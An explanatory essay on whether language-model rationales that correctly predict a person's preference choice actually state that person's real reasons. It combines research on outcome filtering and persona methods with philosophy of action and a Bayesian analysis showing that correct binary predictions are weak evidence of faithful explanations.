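# Do model-written explanations that predict a person's choice state the person's real reasons?

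## How models write explanations of choices, and how the explanations are filtered

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write explanations, called rationales, of why a person preferred one thing to another. Researchers use rationales to train other models and to fit a chatbot to one user's tastes, and some read them to learn about the people who made the choices. Usually nobody asked the person for their reasons, so the model writes the rationale from a record of the two options and the person's choice.

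A model can write many rationales for a single choice, so researchers need a way to pick among them. They often use an outcome filter. The model writes a rationale and then predicts which option the person took, and the rationale is kept only if the prediction matches the actual choice. This takes little work, because the choice is already on record and nobody has to read the rationales. But the filter never compares a rationale with anything the person thought, so it doesn't show whether the rationales it keeps are true of the person.

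### Preference pairs and the models that predict them

Models write these explanations from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the person preferred. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a factual question and picks reply A, which is short and cites a source, over reply B, which is longer and friendlier but cites nothing. A model explaining this choice might propose that the user likes brevity, wanted a source, or disliked B's chatty tone. Each explanation is sensible and points to A. The real reason is whatever consideration, or considerations, led this user to choose A this time. A lucky rationale is one that passes the outcome filter but misses the real reason.

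Developers collect preference pairs in large numbers to build reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. A reward model typically gives each response a score, and developers use the scores to steer a chatbot toward answers people like. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, write the picture for a single user $u$ as a hidden function $R_u$ that assigns a number to every reply. What anyone observes is only the sign of a difference:

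$$y = \operatorname{sign}\left(R_u(q,\tau_1) - R_u(q,\tau_2)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two replies, and $y$ is $+1$ if the user preferred the first and $-1$ if the second. In the example, $y$ records only that A beat B, not by how much or what about A made the user prefer it. Ryan and colleagues use the term "preference attribution" for the difficulty of recovering why a user chose a reply, and they describe a click as "an uncertain observation of the true user preference". They point out that without further feedback, it is hard to know whether the user chose a reply for its content or its presentation.

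A reward model that outputs only scores gives no explanation. Rationales come from a general-purpose language model that acts as the judge and writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it names a winner. Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can influence the verdict that follows, though it is harder to establish whether it does in a given case. Researchers can then have the model judge many times and discard the attempts that fail some test, which is called rejection sampling. The outcome filter is one such test. It would have removed a rationale that said people enjoy warmth and predicted B, but kept the ones that cited brevity, the source or the grating tone.

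### From guesses to a persona

Ryan and colleagues built SynthesizeMe, a method that personalises a reward model for a user who has supplied only a few pairs, often five to fifteen. They tested it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public collection in which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and PRISM, a public international dataset focused on values and controversial opinions. They sorted each user's conversations by time, then used the first 50% for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for the final test.

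A model first receives a training pair and no information about the user. The prompt asks for one to three speculations about the person's preferences or persona, and adds that "It's okay to be wrong". The model reasons, then answers "First" or "Second". Its rationale is kept if the guess matches the user's choice and discarded otherwise. Ryan and colleagues call the reasoning at this stage "purely speculation".

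One pass of this kind over a random subset of the training pairs produces one set of surviving rationales. The method runs ten such trials and keeps the set that best helps the model predict the validation pairs. In a single call, a language model uses that set to write a persona, usually a paragraph describing what the user likes. The model is then given the persona and goes through the training pairs again, and ten more trials select the worked examples that accompany the persona in the final prompt.

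Ryan and colleagues mistakenly write that they "reject reasoning traces that improve prediction on the validation set", when their method keeps them. Their algorithm adds a rationale to the set if and only if the guess was right, and their formula selects the trial with the highest validation accuracy from the ten. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) also describes the method as keeping the traces that recover the user's choice.

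Both tests are fairly coarse. The second uses a fifth of a user's pairs for validation, and the median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven pairs, which leaves one or two. Only two or three scores are then possible, so ties among ten trials are unavoidable. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, which leaves four or five for validation. For the first test, Ryan and colleagues report how often a model given the same prompt picks the right reply without any information about the user. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the three models in their main comparison, did so 56.7% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 54.4% on PRISM, where chance is 50%. These pairs are hard by design, since the benchmark leaves out cases that five strong models all judged correctly. But if the guesses inside the procedure are about as accurate as those in the benchmark, the first test lets through a little more than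 half of what the model writes.

A choice that the model fails to guess contributes no rationale. In the first round the model guesses without knowing whose choice it is, so the choices that drop out will tend to be those where the user departs from what a model expects of people in general. These are arguably the most informative choices for a portrait of an individual. The second round, in which the model uses the persona, may recover some of them, but only after the persona has been built without them.

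Personas can vary with the model that writes them. Ryan and colleagues print the personas that ten different models wrote for one randomly sampled PRISM user. The personas have much in common, including a liking for practical information, but differ on other points. Llama 3.1 8B describes someone who values usefulness over elaborate or overly detailed responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash describes a pragmatic person who dislikes wordiness. Llama 3.3 70B describes someone who probably appreciates detail and responds well to friendly, enthusiastic language. In the example of the two replies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would tend to give brevity as the reason for choosing A, while Llama 3.3 70B would have some trouble predicting A at all unless it relied on the source.

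The prompt that asks for the persona was also selected for prediction accuracy. An automatic optimiser rewrote it and kept the wording that most improved accuracy for a separate group of users. The chosen version for Llama 3.1 8B tells the model to imagine being a detective on a case of "eerie and surreal events", and one of its sample personas is "Alex", aged 30, although the procedure supplies no names or ages. Across the main experiments, SynthesizeMe still raised accuracy over the best prompt-only alternative by up to 4.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. For the largest model, most of the gain came from the worked examples rather than the persona. This suggests that choosing a prompt because it improves prediction only loosely constrains what the prompt says.

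### Reconstructing raters' thinking from their ratings

The same filter works on numerical ratings. Many evaluation datasets hold nothing but scores, such as how complex a short story is from 1 to 5, because writing down the thinking behind a score costs an annotator much more time than giving one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, set out to rebuild the missing thinking from the scores alone. They give a reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers) an item $x_i$ together with the codebook, which is the set of written guidelines that the human raters used. The model produces $k$ separate traces, each of which ends in a rating. Writing $t'_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th trace, $y'_{i,j}$ for the rating at its end and $y_i$ for the human rating, the retained set is

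$$T'_i = \{\, t'_{i,j} : j \in \{1,\dots,k\},\ y'_{i,j} = y_i \,\}$$

The set contains every trace that ended on the human rating. Zhang and colleagues set $k$ to 16 and use the first trace in the set as the reconstruction, without ranking the traces. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts at the two-reply example ended on the human rating, and one of those mentions the source while the other three mention brevity. If the one about the source came first, the reconstructed thinking would be about the source.

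Reconstructed traces generally helped models agree with human raters. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement mainly by Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two raters put pairs of items in the same order; it is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model on the traces, its average tau across eight rating tasks rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training the same model on the ratings alone left it at 0.191, so the text of the traces added something the ratings did not. For commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, they had a model distil the traces into clearer guidelines, and the average tau of four such models rose from 0.316 to 0.361. But on rating how engaging a short story is, perhaps the most subjective task, fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowered tau from 0.275 to 0.048, which Zhang and colleagues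 attribute to a possible shortage of good data.

These numbers measure agreement about ratings. Zhang and colleagues say early on that testing whether the traces are valid accounts of the raters' thinking is "beyond the scope of this paper", and that a trace which reaches the human label is more likely, though not guaranteed, to approximate that thinking. In the conclusion, however, they call the traces "high-fidelity proxies for the reasoning paths of human judges". The paper doesn't support this stronger wording, because none of its experiments compares a trace with a rater's own account.

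Another problem with calling the traces anyone's thinking is that the human rating is generally an aggregate. Where a dataset had several raters per item, Zhang and colleagues dropped the items with the most disagreement and took the median rating for each remaining item. If two raters gave a story a 2 because the plot was thin and a third gave it a 3 for the imagery, the trace explains the median of 2, but it isn't obvious whose rating that is. Zhang and colleagues list inferring traces for individual raters as future work.

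### A filter built for questions with known answers

The outcome filter comes from research on teaching language models to reason, where it made more sense. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach a model to reason without paying people to write thousands of worked solutions. They showed the model a few examples of reasoning and had it attempt many questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. They justified the filter with one assumption, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.

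The STaR loop worked very well by the standards of 2022. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, the small model GPT-J scored 36.6% when it reasoned from a few examples, 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers, and 68.8% with the STaR loop. *Generative Reward Models (2024)* describes the same method for reward modelling and notes that it requires no ground-truth rationales. The filter in SynthesizeMe works the same way, with the person's choice in place of the correct answer.

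Substituting a person's choice for a correct answer changes what the filter needs to check. In arithmetic, any valid derivation of the right sum is a good one, whoever wrote it. But a rationale for someone's choice makes a claim about that person, so it can be a good argument for choosing A and still misstate why the user chose A.

Zelikman and colleagues also observed that the filter weakens as the number of possible answers shrinks. In arithmetic, a wrong intermediate step nearly always produced a wrong total, so bad reasoning seldom got through. With five options, a model picks the right one by chance about 20% of the time. They collected examples of correct answers with useless support. In one, the question was what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was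 "tree". They warned that the method yields "many poor rationales" for decisions between two options, which include preference pairs, and they named filtering bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem.

Zhu and colleagues consider rejection sampling effective for binary preferences because, with enough samples, some rationale will reach the observed choice. This makes the filter useful for getting a rationale for every choice, but it also makes passing the filter weak evidence of a rationale's quality.

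In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues tried to get more reasoning traces through their filter by sampling repeatedly at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random). This produced more correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning, and models trained on the results got worse. Zhang and colleagues draw sixteen samples per item at a temperature of 1.0. Their generators are far stronger than GPT-J, which Zelikman and colleagues used, and the gains from training on the traces make it unlikely that most of them are nonsense. But coherent reasoning would produce the same gains even if it wasn't the rater's.

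### Writing before and after the choice is revealed

The rationales described so far are forward rationales, which the model writes before learning the choice. A model writes a backward rationale after seeing the choice. Zelikman and colleagues used both. Their training loop could not learn from questions the model kept getting wrong, so for those questions they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint from the training data, as if the model had reached the answer unaided. This step, which they called rationalization, raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%.

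Forward rationales look like the more trustworthy kind, since each one could have led to a wrong prediction and didn't. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the backward kind with a customer who orders orange juice: "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but thirst would more naturally lead to water. The outcome filter narrows the gap, however, because it lets the choice back in at the selection stage. Let $p(r \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes rationale $r$ for the pair $x$, and $p(y \mid x, r)$ the probability that it then predicts the actual choice $y$. The rationales that survive the filter follow the distribution

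$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

which is the model's distribution over rationales given the choice. This is also what Zelikman and colleagues are after when they supply the answer as a hint.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model attributes the click to brevity in 50% of its attempts, to the source in 20% and to the grating tone in 5%. In the other 25%, it reasons that people like warmth and predicts B. If the rationales favouring A always lead to a prediction of A, the filter removes the last group, and the remaining explanations are 67% brevity, 27% source and 7% tone. Filtering by this user's click leaves the ratio of brevity to source at 5 to 2, which reflects how often the model gives each explanation.

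Asking a model directly for a backward rationale approximates the same distribution more roughly, because the rationale may not support the choice. In one of the failures that Zelikman and colleagues report, a model that had learned to rely on hints was asked where a man might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It explained that people wait for flights at airports, then gave the hinted answer, "train station". Zhang and colleagues guard against this in a backward version of their method. They show the model the human rating, remove any mention of the rating from the explanation it writes, and have another model check that the remaining text still leads to the same rating. Measured by Kendall's tau, guidelines distilled from these explanations did about as well as guidelines from forward traces on two of three tasks. They did clearly worse on the third, rating how engaging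 short stories are (0.330 against 0.380, from a starting point of 0.303).

*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses backward rationales with no outcome filter. It trains models to stand in for the populations of five countries. For each preference pair, a language model sees the person's demographic details and which reply the person preferred, then explains the choice through personality traits, cultural dimensions, values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. *PALMs* is among the most careful papers in this literature in how it treats these texts. It describes them as plausible explanations, "not inferred ground truths about the user's inner states". It also excludes them from the training objective, so that the model conditions on them without learning to reproduce them word for word, on the grounds that many rationales are equally plausible for any given choice.

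In *Whose Boat Does it Float? (2025)*, language models work backward from a choice between two replies. They infer one persona for someone who would prefer the chosen reply and another for someone who would prefer the rejected one, and they produce accurate explanations for both. For the user in the example, a model could explain picking A by describing a busy reader who checks sources, but it could have explained picking B just as fluently. This suits the paper's aim of serving people with uncommon tastes as well as typical ones. However, it also means that a good explanation is very weak evidence of why a particular user picked A.

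### What people do with the surviving rationales

Zhang and colleagues use rationales to train automated raters. For that purpose, a rationale is good if the trained rater agrees with people more often, whether or not the rationale is true. This mostly applies to personalised reward models too. If a SynthesizeMe persona says that the user likes brevity, when the user actually wants sources, the predictions will still be right as long as the short replies are also the ones with sources. They will start to go wrong when long, well-sourced replies appear. The error also matters if the user reads the persona. Ryan and colleagues count readability among the persona's advantages over the strings of numbers that rival methods use to represent a user, and argue that transparency allows people to understand and even intervene in what a personalised system does to them. But users can correct a system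 through its persona only if the persona describes them accurately.

Whether the rationales state people's real reasons matters more when researchers read them as findings about people. Ryan and colleagues sorted the Chatbot Arena personas into thirteen clusters, from "Analytical Depth" with 93 personas to "Humor and Playfulness" with 8, and suggest that the method could serve as "a window into the true preferences and behavior of your users". Zhang and colleagues propose training new human annotators on the inferred traces. Those annotators would then learn how to rate from reasoning that no earlier annotator is known to have used.

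## What makes an explanation the person's real reason

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson drew this distinction in a 1963 essay, the first in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). For example, a user may value sources, notice that reply A cites one, and choose A, but only because it was short. A rationale that named the source would describe the user's tastes correctly but give the wrong reason for this choice.

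### Having a reason and acting for it

For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be anything from a lifelong taste to a passing fancy. The user in the example has two complete reasons for choosing A: they like short answers and see that A is short, and they like sources and see that A has one. Either reason would make the choice sensible, so we can't infer which one the user acted on from the fact that the choice makes sense. Davidson argued that people act for a reason only when having that reason causes them to act.

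Davidson held that a reason must cause an action to explain it. Some of his contemporaries thought a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern instead, as when we learn that a driver who raised an arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this but denied that it was enough. A driver who is approaching a turn and knows the rules has a reason to raise an arm, but may have raised it to wave to a friend. Speaks (2004), in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says Davidson's main argument for causes is that there is no real alternative account of the "because" in "she did it because she had that reason". A fluent rationale can also fit an action into a pattern without giving the real reason. It makes the click look like the act of a busy reader who wants facts, but the user may be such a reader and still have clicked for some other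 reason.

Reasons also explain an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, which turns on a light and alerts a prowler that he is home. This is all one action, but his desire for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler. The user also did several things with one click: they chose the shorter reply, chose the reply with a source, and added a row to a developer's dataset. The row is the same whichever of these the user had in mind.

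Davidson took reasons to be states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), this is now a minority view, and its main rivals hold that people act in the light of facts or supposed facts. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful, and he broods on her conduct rather than his own beliefs. Rationales also mostly name facts or supposed facts ("A cites a source"), so the dispute matters little for them, except that it draws attention to false beliefs. If A's source was fictitious but the user trusted it, the user still chose A for its source, and anyone who checked the rationale against the facts about A would wrongly mark it down.

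The user may also have had more than one real reason. In the encyclopedia's example, someone might vacuum early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Or they might have both reasons and act on only one. They might also count a second, considerate neighbour's sleep as a reason not to vacuum, and vacuum anyway. A user who chose A may have liked B's warmth and counted it in B's favour, but the record of the choice would not show this.

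### Four properties of a rationale

People easily confuse four properties of a rationale. It can be plausible, meaning a reader would accept it as a reason someone might have. It can predict the choice, meaning the model's prediction was correct. It can be faithful to the model, meaning it reflects what produced the model's prediction. And it can be faithful to the person, meaning it states the person's real reason. The outcome filter checks only whether the prediction was correct.

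Suppose the user chose A because of its source. A rationale that people enjoy warmth, and so would prefer B, is plausible but doesn't predict the choice. Now suppose the model writes that A's source will appeal to the user and predicts A, but would have predicted A whatever it had written, because it favours the reply that comes first in its prompt. This rationale predicts the choice and happens to state the user's real reason, but it isn't faithful to the model. Finally, suppose the model writes that the user will prefer A because it is short, and A's shortness really did produce the prediction. This rationale is plausible, predicts the choice and is faithful to the model, but it gives the wrong reason for the user's choice.

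A rationale can also identify the person's real reason and still predict the wrong choice. A model might correctly write that the user wanted something they could check, but then predict B because a longer reply contains more to check. The filter would discard this rationale for its wrong prediction, even though it is right about the user. Real reasons can sound implausible too. If the user picked A because it spelled "colour" the way they do, a reader comparing several rationales would probably prefer one about sources.

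With these properties separated, a lucky rationale has an exact definition. Let $R$ be the set of considerations that moved the user to make this choice on this occasion, and let $K(r)$ be the considerations that rationale $r$ offers as having moved them. Write $\hat{y}(r)$ for the prediction that came with $r$, and $y$ for the actual choice. Then $r$ is lucky when

$$\hat{y}(r) = y \quad \text{and} \quad K(r) \cap R = \varnothing$$

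A rationale is lucky when the model predicts the user's choice correctly but the rationale cites none of the user's actual reasons. Paraphrases such as "short" and "concise" count as the same reason. If the user chose A for both its brevity and its source, a rationale that mentions only brevity is incomplete but not lucky.

Luck in this sense doesn't have to be rare. The encyclopedia describes someone who looks at a stopped clock showing five and happens to be right about the time. The belief is true, but the actual time played no part in producing it. A rationale that predicts a user's choice from brevity, when the user actually wants sources, is right by a similar accident. Unlike the stopped clock, it can be right repeatedly, as long as the shorter responses are also the ones with sources.

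### Taking a feature away

A natural test of whether a feature mattered is whether the choice would have changed without it. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, proposes testing real reasons this way. Courts increasingly apply a similar "but-for" standard when, for example, a boss fires someone partly for poor work and partly out of illegal prejudice (Verstein, 2018, *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*). The employee wins only if the boss would not have fired them without the prejudice. For the user, the test is whether they would still have preferred A if A had cited nothing.

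The question needs some care. The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out. Lewis held the past fixed up to about the time of the change. So it's no good arguing that a reply without a source would have come from a worse model, would therefore have contained mistakes, and would have lost for that reason. People are also somewhat unpredictable, and losing a feature may make a choice less likely without reversing it. Lewis's version for chancy events asks whether the chance would have been much lower. If $P(A)$ is the chance that the user picks A as written, and $P_{-s}(A)$ is the chance with only the source removed, then the source made a difference when

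$$P_{-s}(A) \ll P(A)$$

A fall from 90% to 30% would count, and a fall from 90% to 88% would not.

The test works well when a person has a general preference that didn't affect this particular choice. Suppose a user values sources in general but was in a hurry and never noticed that A had one. They would have chosen A even without the source, so the test correctly rules out the source as a reason.

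The test fails when the user has two reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose they noticed both A's brevity and its source. Without the source, they would still choose A for its brevity, and without the brevity, they would still choose it for its source. By the test, neither feature influenced the choice, although both did. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no clear judgements about them. Courts can't do that, and Bavli (2018) writes in *Counterfactual Causation* that the common belief that the but-for test fails in these cases has pushed legal standards of causation into "ambiguity and disarray".

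A backup reason causes a similar problem. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills the dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. Had the first not fired, the second would have, and the dictator would still have died. In the same way, a user might choose A because it is short and stop reading. Had A been long, they would have read on, found the source and chosen A for that instead. Brevity was the real reason, but the test misses it because the user would have chosen A either way.

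Suppose someone edits reply A and leaves B alone. Four users who all chose the original A would then choose as follows:

| What moved the user | A as written | A made long | A without its source | A made long, without its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, with an idle liking for sources | A | B | A | B |
| Brevity and the source, neither enough alone | A | B | B | B |
| Brevity and the source, each enough alone | A | A | A | B |
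| Brevity, with the source in reserve | A | A | A | B |

For the users in the bottom two rows, removing both features at once shows that at least one of them mattered. But these two users make the same choices throughout, so no combination of these edits can tell them apart. Lewis solved the assassins case by tracing the steps between cause and effect. Once the first bullet is in the air, the other assassin has already held fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the assassin who shot it. The corresponding step for the user is the moment when they settled on A without having seen the source, which a record of clicks doesn't capture.

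Whether a consideration counts as the person's real reason also depends on how large a part it must have played in the choice. In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, Verstein identifies four widespread legal standards: primary motive, but-for motive, sole motive and any motive. If a user had two sufficient reasons for choosing A, and one was that it was short, "they chose A because it was short" is true under the any-motive standard but false under the sole-motive standard. If we call a rationale lucky only when it names nothing that moved the user, we are applying the any-motive standard, which is the most generous of the four.

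### Causes that are not reasons

Some features pass the counterfactual test without being reasons. Suppose the user chose reply A, which appeared on the left, but would have chosen B if the two replies had swapped places. Position made the difference, but the user didn't regard being on the left as a point in A's favour. For Davidson, a reason has to include something the person saw in the action. Sandis illustrates the distinction with a cow that dies of BSE (mad cow disease), which is the reason for the cow's death but not the cow's reason for dying.

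The user's reason depends on how the position had its effect. Sandis thinks that causes like this one work by changing what people believe about the options. He describes a marketing test, taken from Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, in which housewives spent a few weeks trying the same detergent from three different boxes. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty. They overwhelmingly liked the one in the third box, whose colours the designers considered well balanced. According to Sandis, people buy the better-looking box because they think it holds a better detergent. That is their real reason, even though it is false and the packaging caused them to believe it. He gives the same reading of the well-known experiment in which passers-by favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings.

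Sandis's example of Professor Moody is closer to the case of people who rate stories for datasets. Moody believes he grades essays purely on merit, but his mood affects whether a reference strikes him as pedestrian or imaginative. According to Sandis, Moody's reasons are the merits and faults he sees, and his mood explains why he sees them. A rationale for one of Moody's grades could therefore state his real reasons without mentioning his mood.

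But Sandis goes too far when he writes that the data confirm that packaging and position have their effects precisely because they alter such beliefs. The housewives might have been drawn to one box first, found fault with the other detergents afterwards, and still given the same reports. If position pulled a user toward A without any thought about A's merits, then no consideration moved the user to prefer A, so $R$ is empty. Every rationale that credits A with some merit and passes the filter is then lucky.

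Davidson's requirement and the counterfactual test together rule out position as a reason, but they don't fully define acting for a reason. Speaks quotes a later example of Davidson's, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His want and his belief caused the slip, yet he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson had already noted in 1963 that meeting all his conditions was not enough. Few clicks happen the way the climber's slip did, so for preference pairs this gap matters much less than position effects or cases where a person had more reasons than they needed.

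### Thirst and orange juice

A rationale can also be true of the person, pass the counterfactual test and still explain too little. Thirst is such a rationale for the customer who orders orange juice in the café example from Zhu and colleagues. Without thirst, the customer might have ordered nothing, but thirst made no difference to whether they ordered juice or water. Davidson points out that indefinitely many actions would satisfy a given want. Whether thirst passes the test therefore depends on whether one compares ordering juice with ordering nothing or with ordering water.

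*Beyond Rationalism*, a paper on how reasons explain actions, rejects the assumption that explaining an action requires explaining why the person chose it over the alternatives. On the paper's view, thirst could be a good explanation of the order. But a preference pair records a comparison, so a rationale for choosing A over B has to cite something that counted, for the user, in favour of A rather than B. "The user wanted an answer to their question" is no doubt true, and it explains why they read the replies, but it doesn't explain why they chose A, because both replies offered an answer.

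Zhu and colleagues prefer the explanation "I like orange juice", which favours juice over water but may not be why the customer ordered juice this time. The customer may like orange juice but have ordered it today because the café's water tasted of chlorine. Zhu and colleagues value the more specific explanation partly because it supports better predictions, and they acknowledge that predictive success doesn't establish that a rationale recovers the person's actual reasoning. A specific explanation can miss the real reason as easily as a vague one, and it is more likely to pass the outcome filter because it points firmly to the observed choice.

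### Lasting preferences and single choices

"I like orange juice" describes a lasting taste, while "I was feeling thirsty" describes one moment in a café. Many rationales make both kinds of claim, such as that the user likes short replies and chose A for that reason. The claim about the taste can be true when the claim about the choice is false, as with the hurried user who values sources but never noticed the one in A. A rationale can also be right about the choice but wrong about the taste, as when someone who generally enjoys long answers picks a short one because their train is about to arrive.

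Davidson discusses a similar confusion about vanity. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle took "he boasted from vanity" to mean, roughly, that the man does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he gets the chance. Critics objected that a man may boast from vanity just once. Davidson thought this objection might be fair, and he kept the part of Ryle's analysis that applies to the single occasion, which is that the man wanted admiration and believed boasting would get it.

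A claim about a user's lasting tastes needs different evidence from a claim about why they made a particular choice. The user's other choices are direct evidence of whether they like short replies, and a researcher can collect more of them, but they are only indirect evidence of why the user chose A on one occasion. A persona describes lasting tastes, so it can be accurate even if many of the rationales behind it are wrong about particular choices. A reconstruction of a rater's thinking, such as those that Zhang and colleagues produce, is a claim about one episode, so it is accurate only if it is right about that episode.

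Knowing the real reason for one choice may not help much with predicting the next. Davidson argued that generalisations linking reasons to actions can't be sharpened into laws that give accurate predictions. The consideration that looks like the reason afterwards was often one of many at the time, and anyone predicting the choice would have to weigh them all. He adds that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing which blows will break which windows. Someone could know that the user chose A for its source and still not know whether they would choose a sourced reply over a much friendlier one tomorrow.

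### From a correct prediction to a real reason

Trusting the rationales that survive the outcome filter therefore requires an argument that leads from a correct prediction to what moved the person on that occasion. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rationale that missed the real reason would seldom predict the choice.
2. The rationale produced the prediction.
3. So a rationale that survives the outcome filter probably states the real reason.

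Premise 1 is plausible when most wrong explanations would point to the other option, and much less plausible when they would point to the same one. It is also stronger than Zhu and colleagues' motivating hypothesis that rationales closer to a person's true reasoning help a model predict that person's actions. Their hypothesis could be correct even if rationales far from the truth predicted almost as well. Premise 2 matters because if a model would have predicted A whatever it wrote, its rationale can't be credited with the correct prediction.

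Researchers can't observe people's real reasons, so most checks compare the model's rationales with the reasons people state. This works only if stated reasons are reliable. Sandis thinks they generally are, and argues that no evidence shows that people are systematically deceived about the considerations they act on. Davidson also thought that people usually know their reasons without needing evidence, but he allowed that they can be wrong, particularly when they have two reasons and like only one of them. For example, someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive made them do it. Similarly, a user might sincerely tell a researcher that they chose A because of its source when they actually chose it because it was short.

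## How much a correct prediction proves

According to premise 1, a rationale that missed the real reason would rarely predict the choice. The strength of the argument depends on how rarely this happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relationship.

### One correct prediction

Suppose a model writes 100 rationales, each for a different user's choice between two replies, and 30 of them state the real reason. (The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real share.) Those 30 lead to the right prediction 90% of the time, not always, because a model can identify what mattered to a user and still misjudge which reply has more of it. The other 70 are right half the time, by chance. The outcome filter, which keeps only rationales that led to a correct prediction, then keeps 27 of the 30 and 35 of the 70. This raises the share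 that state the real reason from 30% to about 44% (27 of 62), but most of the rationales it keeps still predicted correctly by chance.

In symbols, let $F = 1$ when a rationale is faithful to the person and $C = 1$ when its prediction matches the choice. Write $p$ for the share of all rationales that are faithful to the person, $a$ for how often those predict correctly, and $b$ for how often the rest do. A rationale can survive by stating the real reason and predicting correctly, which happens with probability $pa$, or by missing the real reason and predicting correctly anyway, which happens with probability $(1-p)b$. The share of survivors that state the real reason is the first of these divided by their sum:

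$$P(F=1 \mid C=1) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} = \frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.35} \approx 0.44$$

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(F=1 \mid C=1)}{P(F=0 \mid C=1)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The odds that a rationale is true start at 3 to 7, a probability of 30%, and a correct prediction multiplies those odds by $a/b$, here 1.8. When wrong rationales predict a choice between two options at chance, $a/b$ can't exceed 2. So even if true rationales predicted perfectly, one correct prediction would raise that probability from 30% to only 46%.

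Premise 1 amounts to the claim that $b$ is small. With the other two numbers held fixed, the result varies enormously with $b$:

| How often a wrong rationale predicts correctly | Share of survivors that state the real reason |
|---|---|
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 50% (a guess between two options) | 44% |
| 20% (a guess among five options) | 66% |
| 0.1% (a guess at a whole number from 0 to 999) | 99.7% |

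The table shows why the filter suits arithmetic better than choices between two options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models that judge pairs of replies in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They note that developers often make guessing harder by deleting multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data or rewriting them as open questions. Developers can't do this with a preference between two replies.

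For preferences, 50% may be too low an estimate of how often a wrong rationale predicts the choice, because plausible reasons tend to agree about which reply is better. In the earlier example of the short reply with a source, only the rationales about warmth pointed to B. If the source was the real reason, 69% of the wrong rationales still predicted the choice, so the filter raised the share of rationales citing the source only from 20% to 27%.

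If the model saw the choice beforehand and every rationale passes, $a$ and $b$ are both 100%, and the share of true rationales stays at 30%. Backward rationales aren't necessarily worse than forward ones, because a model that knows what the user chose may write more true rationales to begin with, which would make $p$ higher. But filtering them doesn't raise the share above $p$ or show what $p$ is. The starting share also matters a great deal for forward rationales. If $p$ were 10% instead of 30%, a correct prediction would raise the share only to 17%.

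### Several correct predictions

A claim about a user's lasting tastes, such as that they like short replies, can be tested on several choices, though correct predictions are still only indirect evidence of why the user made any one choice. Suppose the claim predicts five choices correctly, and that whether it is right about one choice is independent of whether it is right about the others. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $a/b$. If rival claims predict no better than chance, the five predictions together multiply the odds by $1.8^5$, or about 19, which raises the share of true rationales from 30% to 89%.

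Five correct predictions are much weaker evidence when the wrong rationales also predict well. A user who wants sources may also pick the shorter reply 80% of the time, because sourced replies in the data are often short. When a wrong rationale predicts correctly 80% of the time, each success multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125. Five successes multiply the odds by 1.8, the same as one success against rationales that predict no better than chance, and raise the share to only 44%.

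| Correct predictions in a row | Rivals guess at random | Rivals are right 80% of the time | Rivals always predict the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 89% | 44% | 30% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% | 30% |

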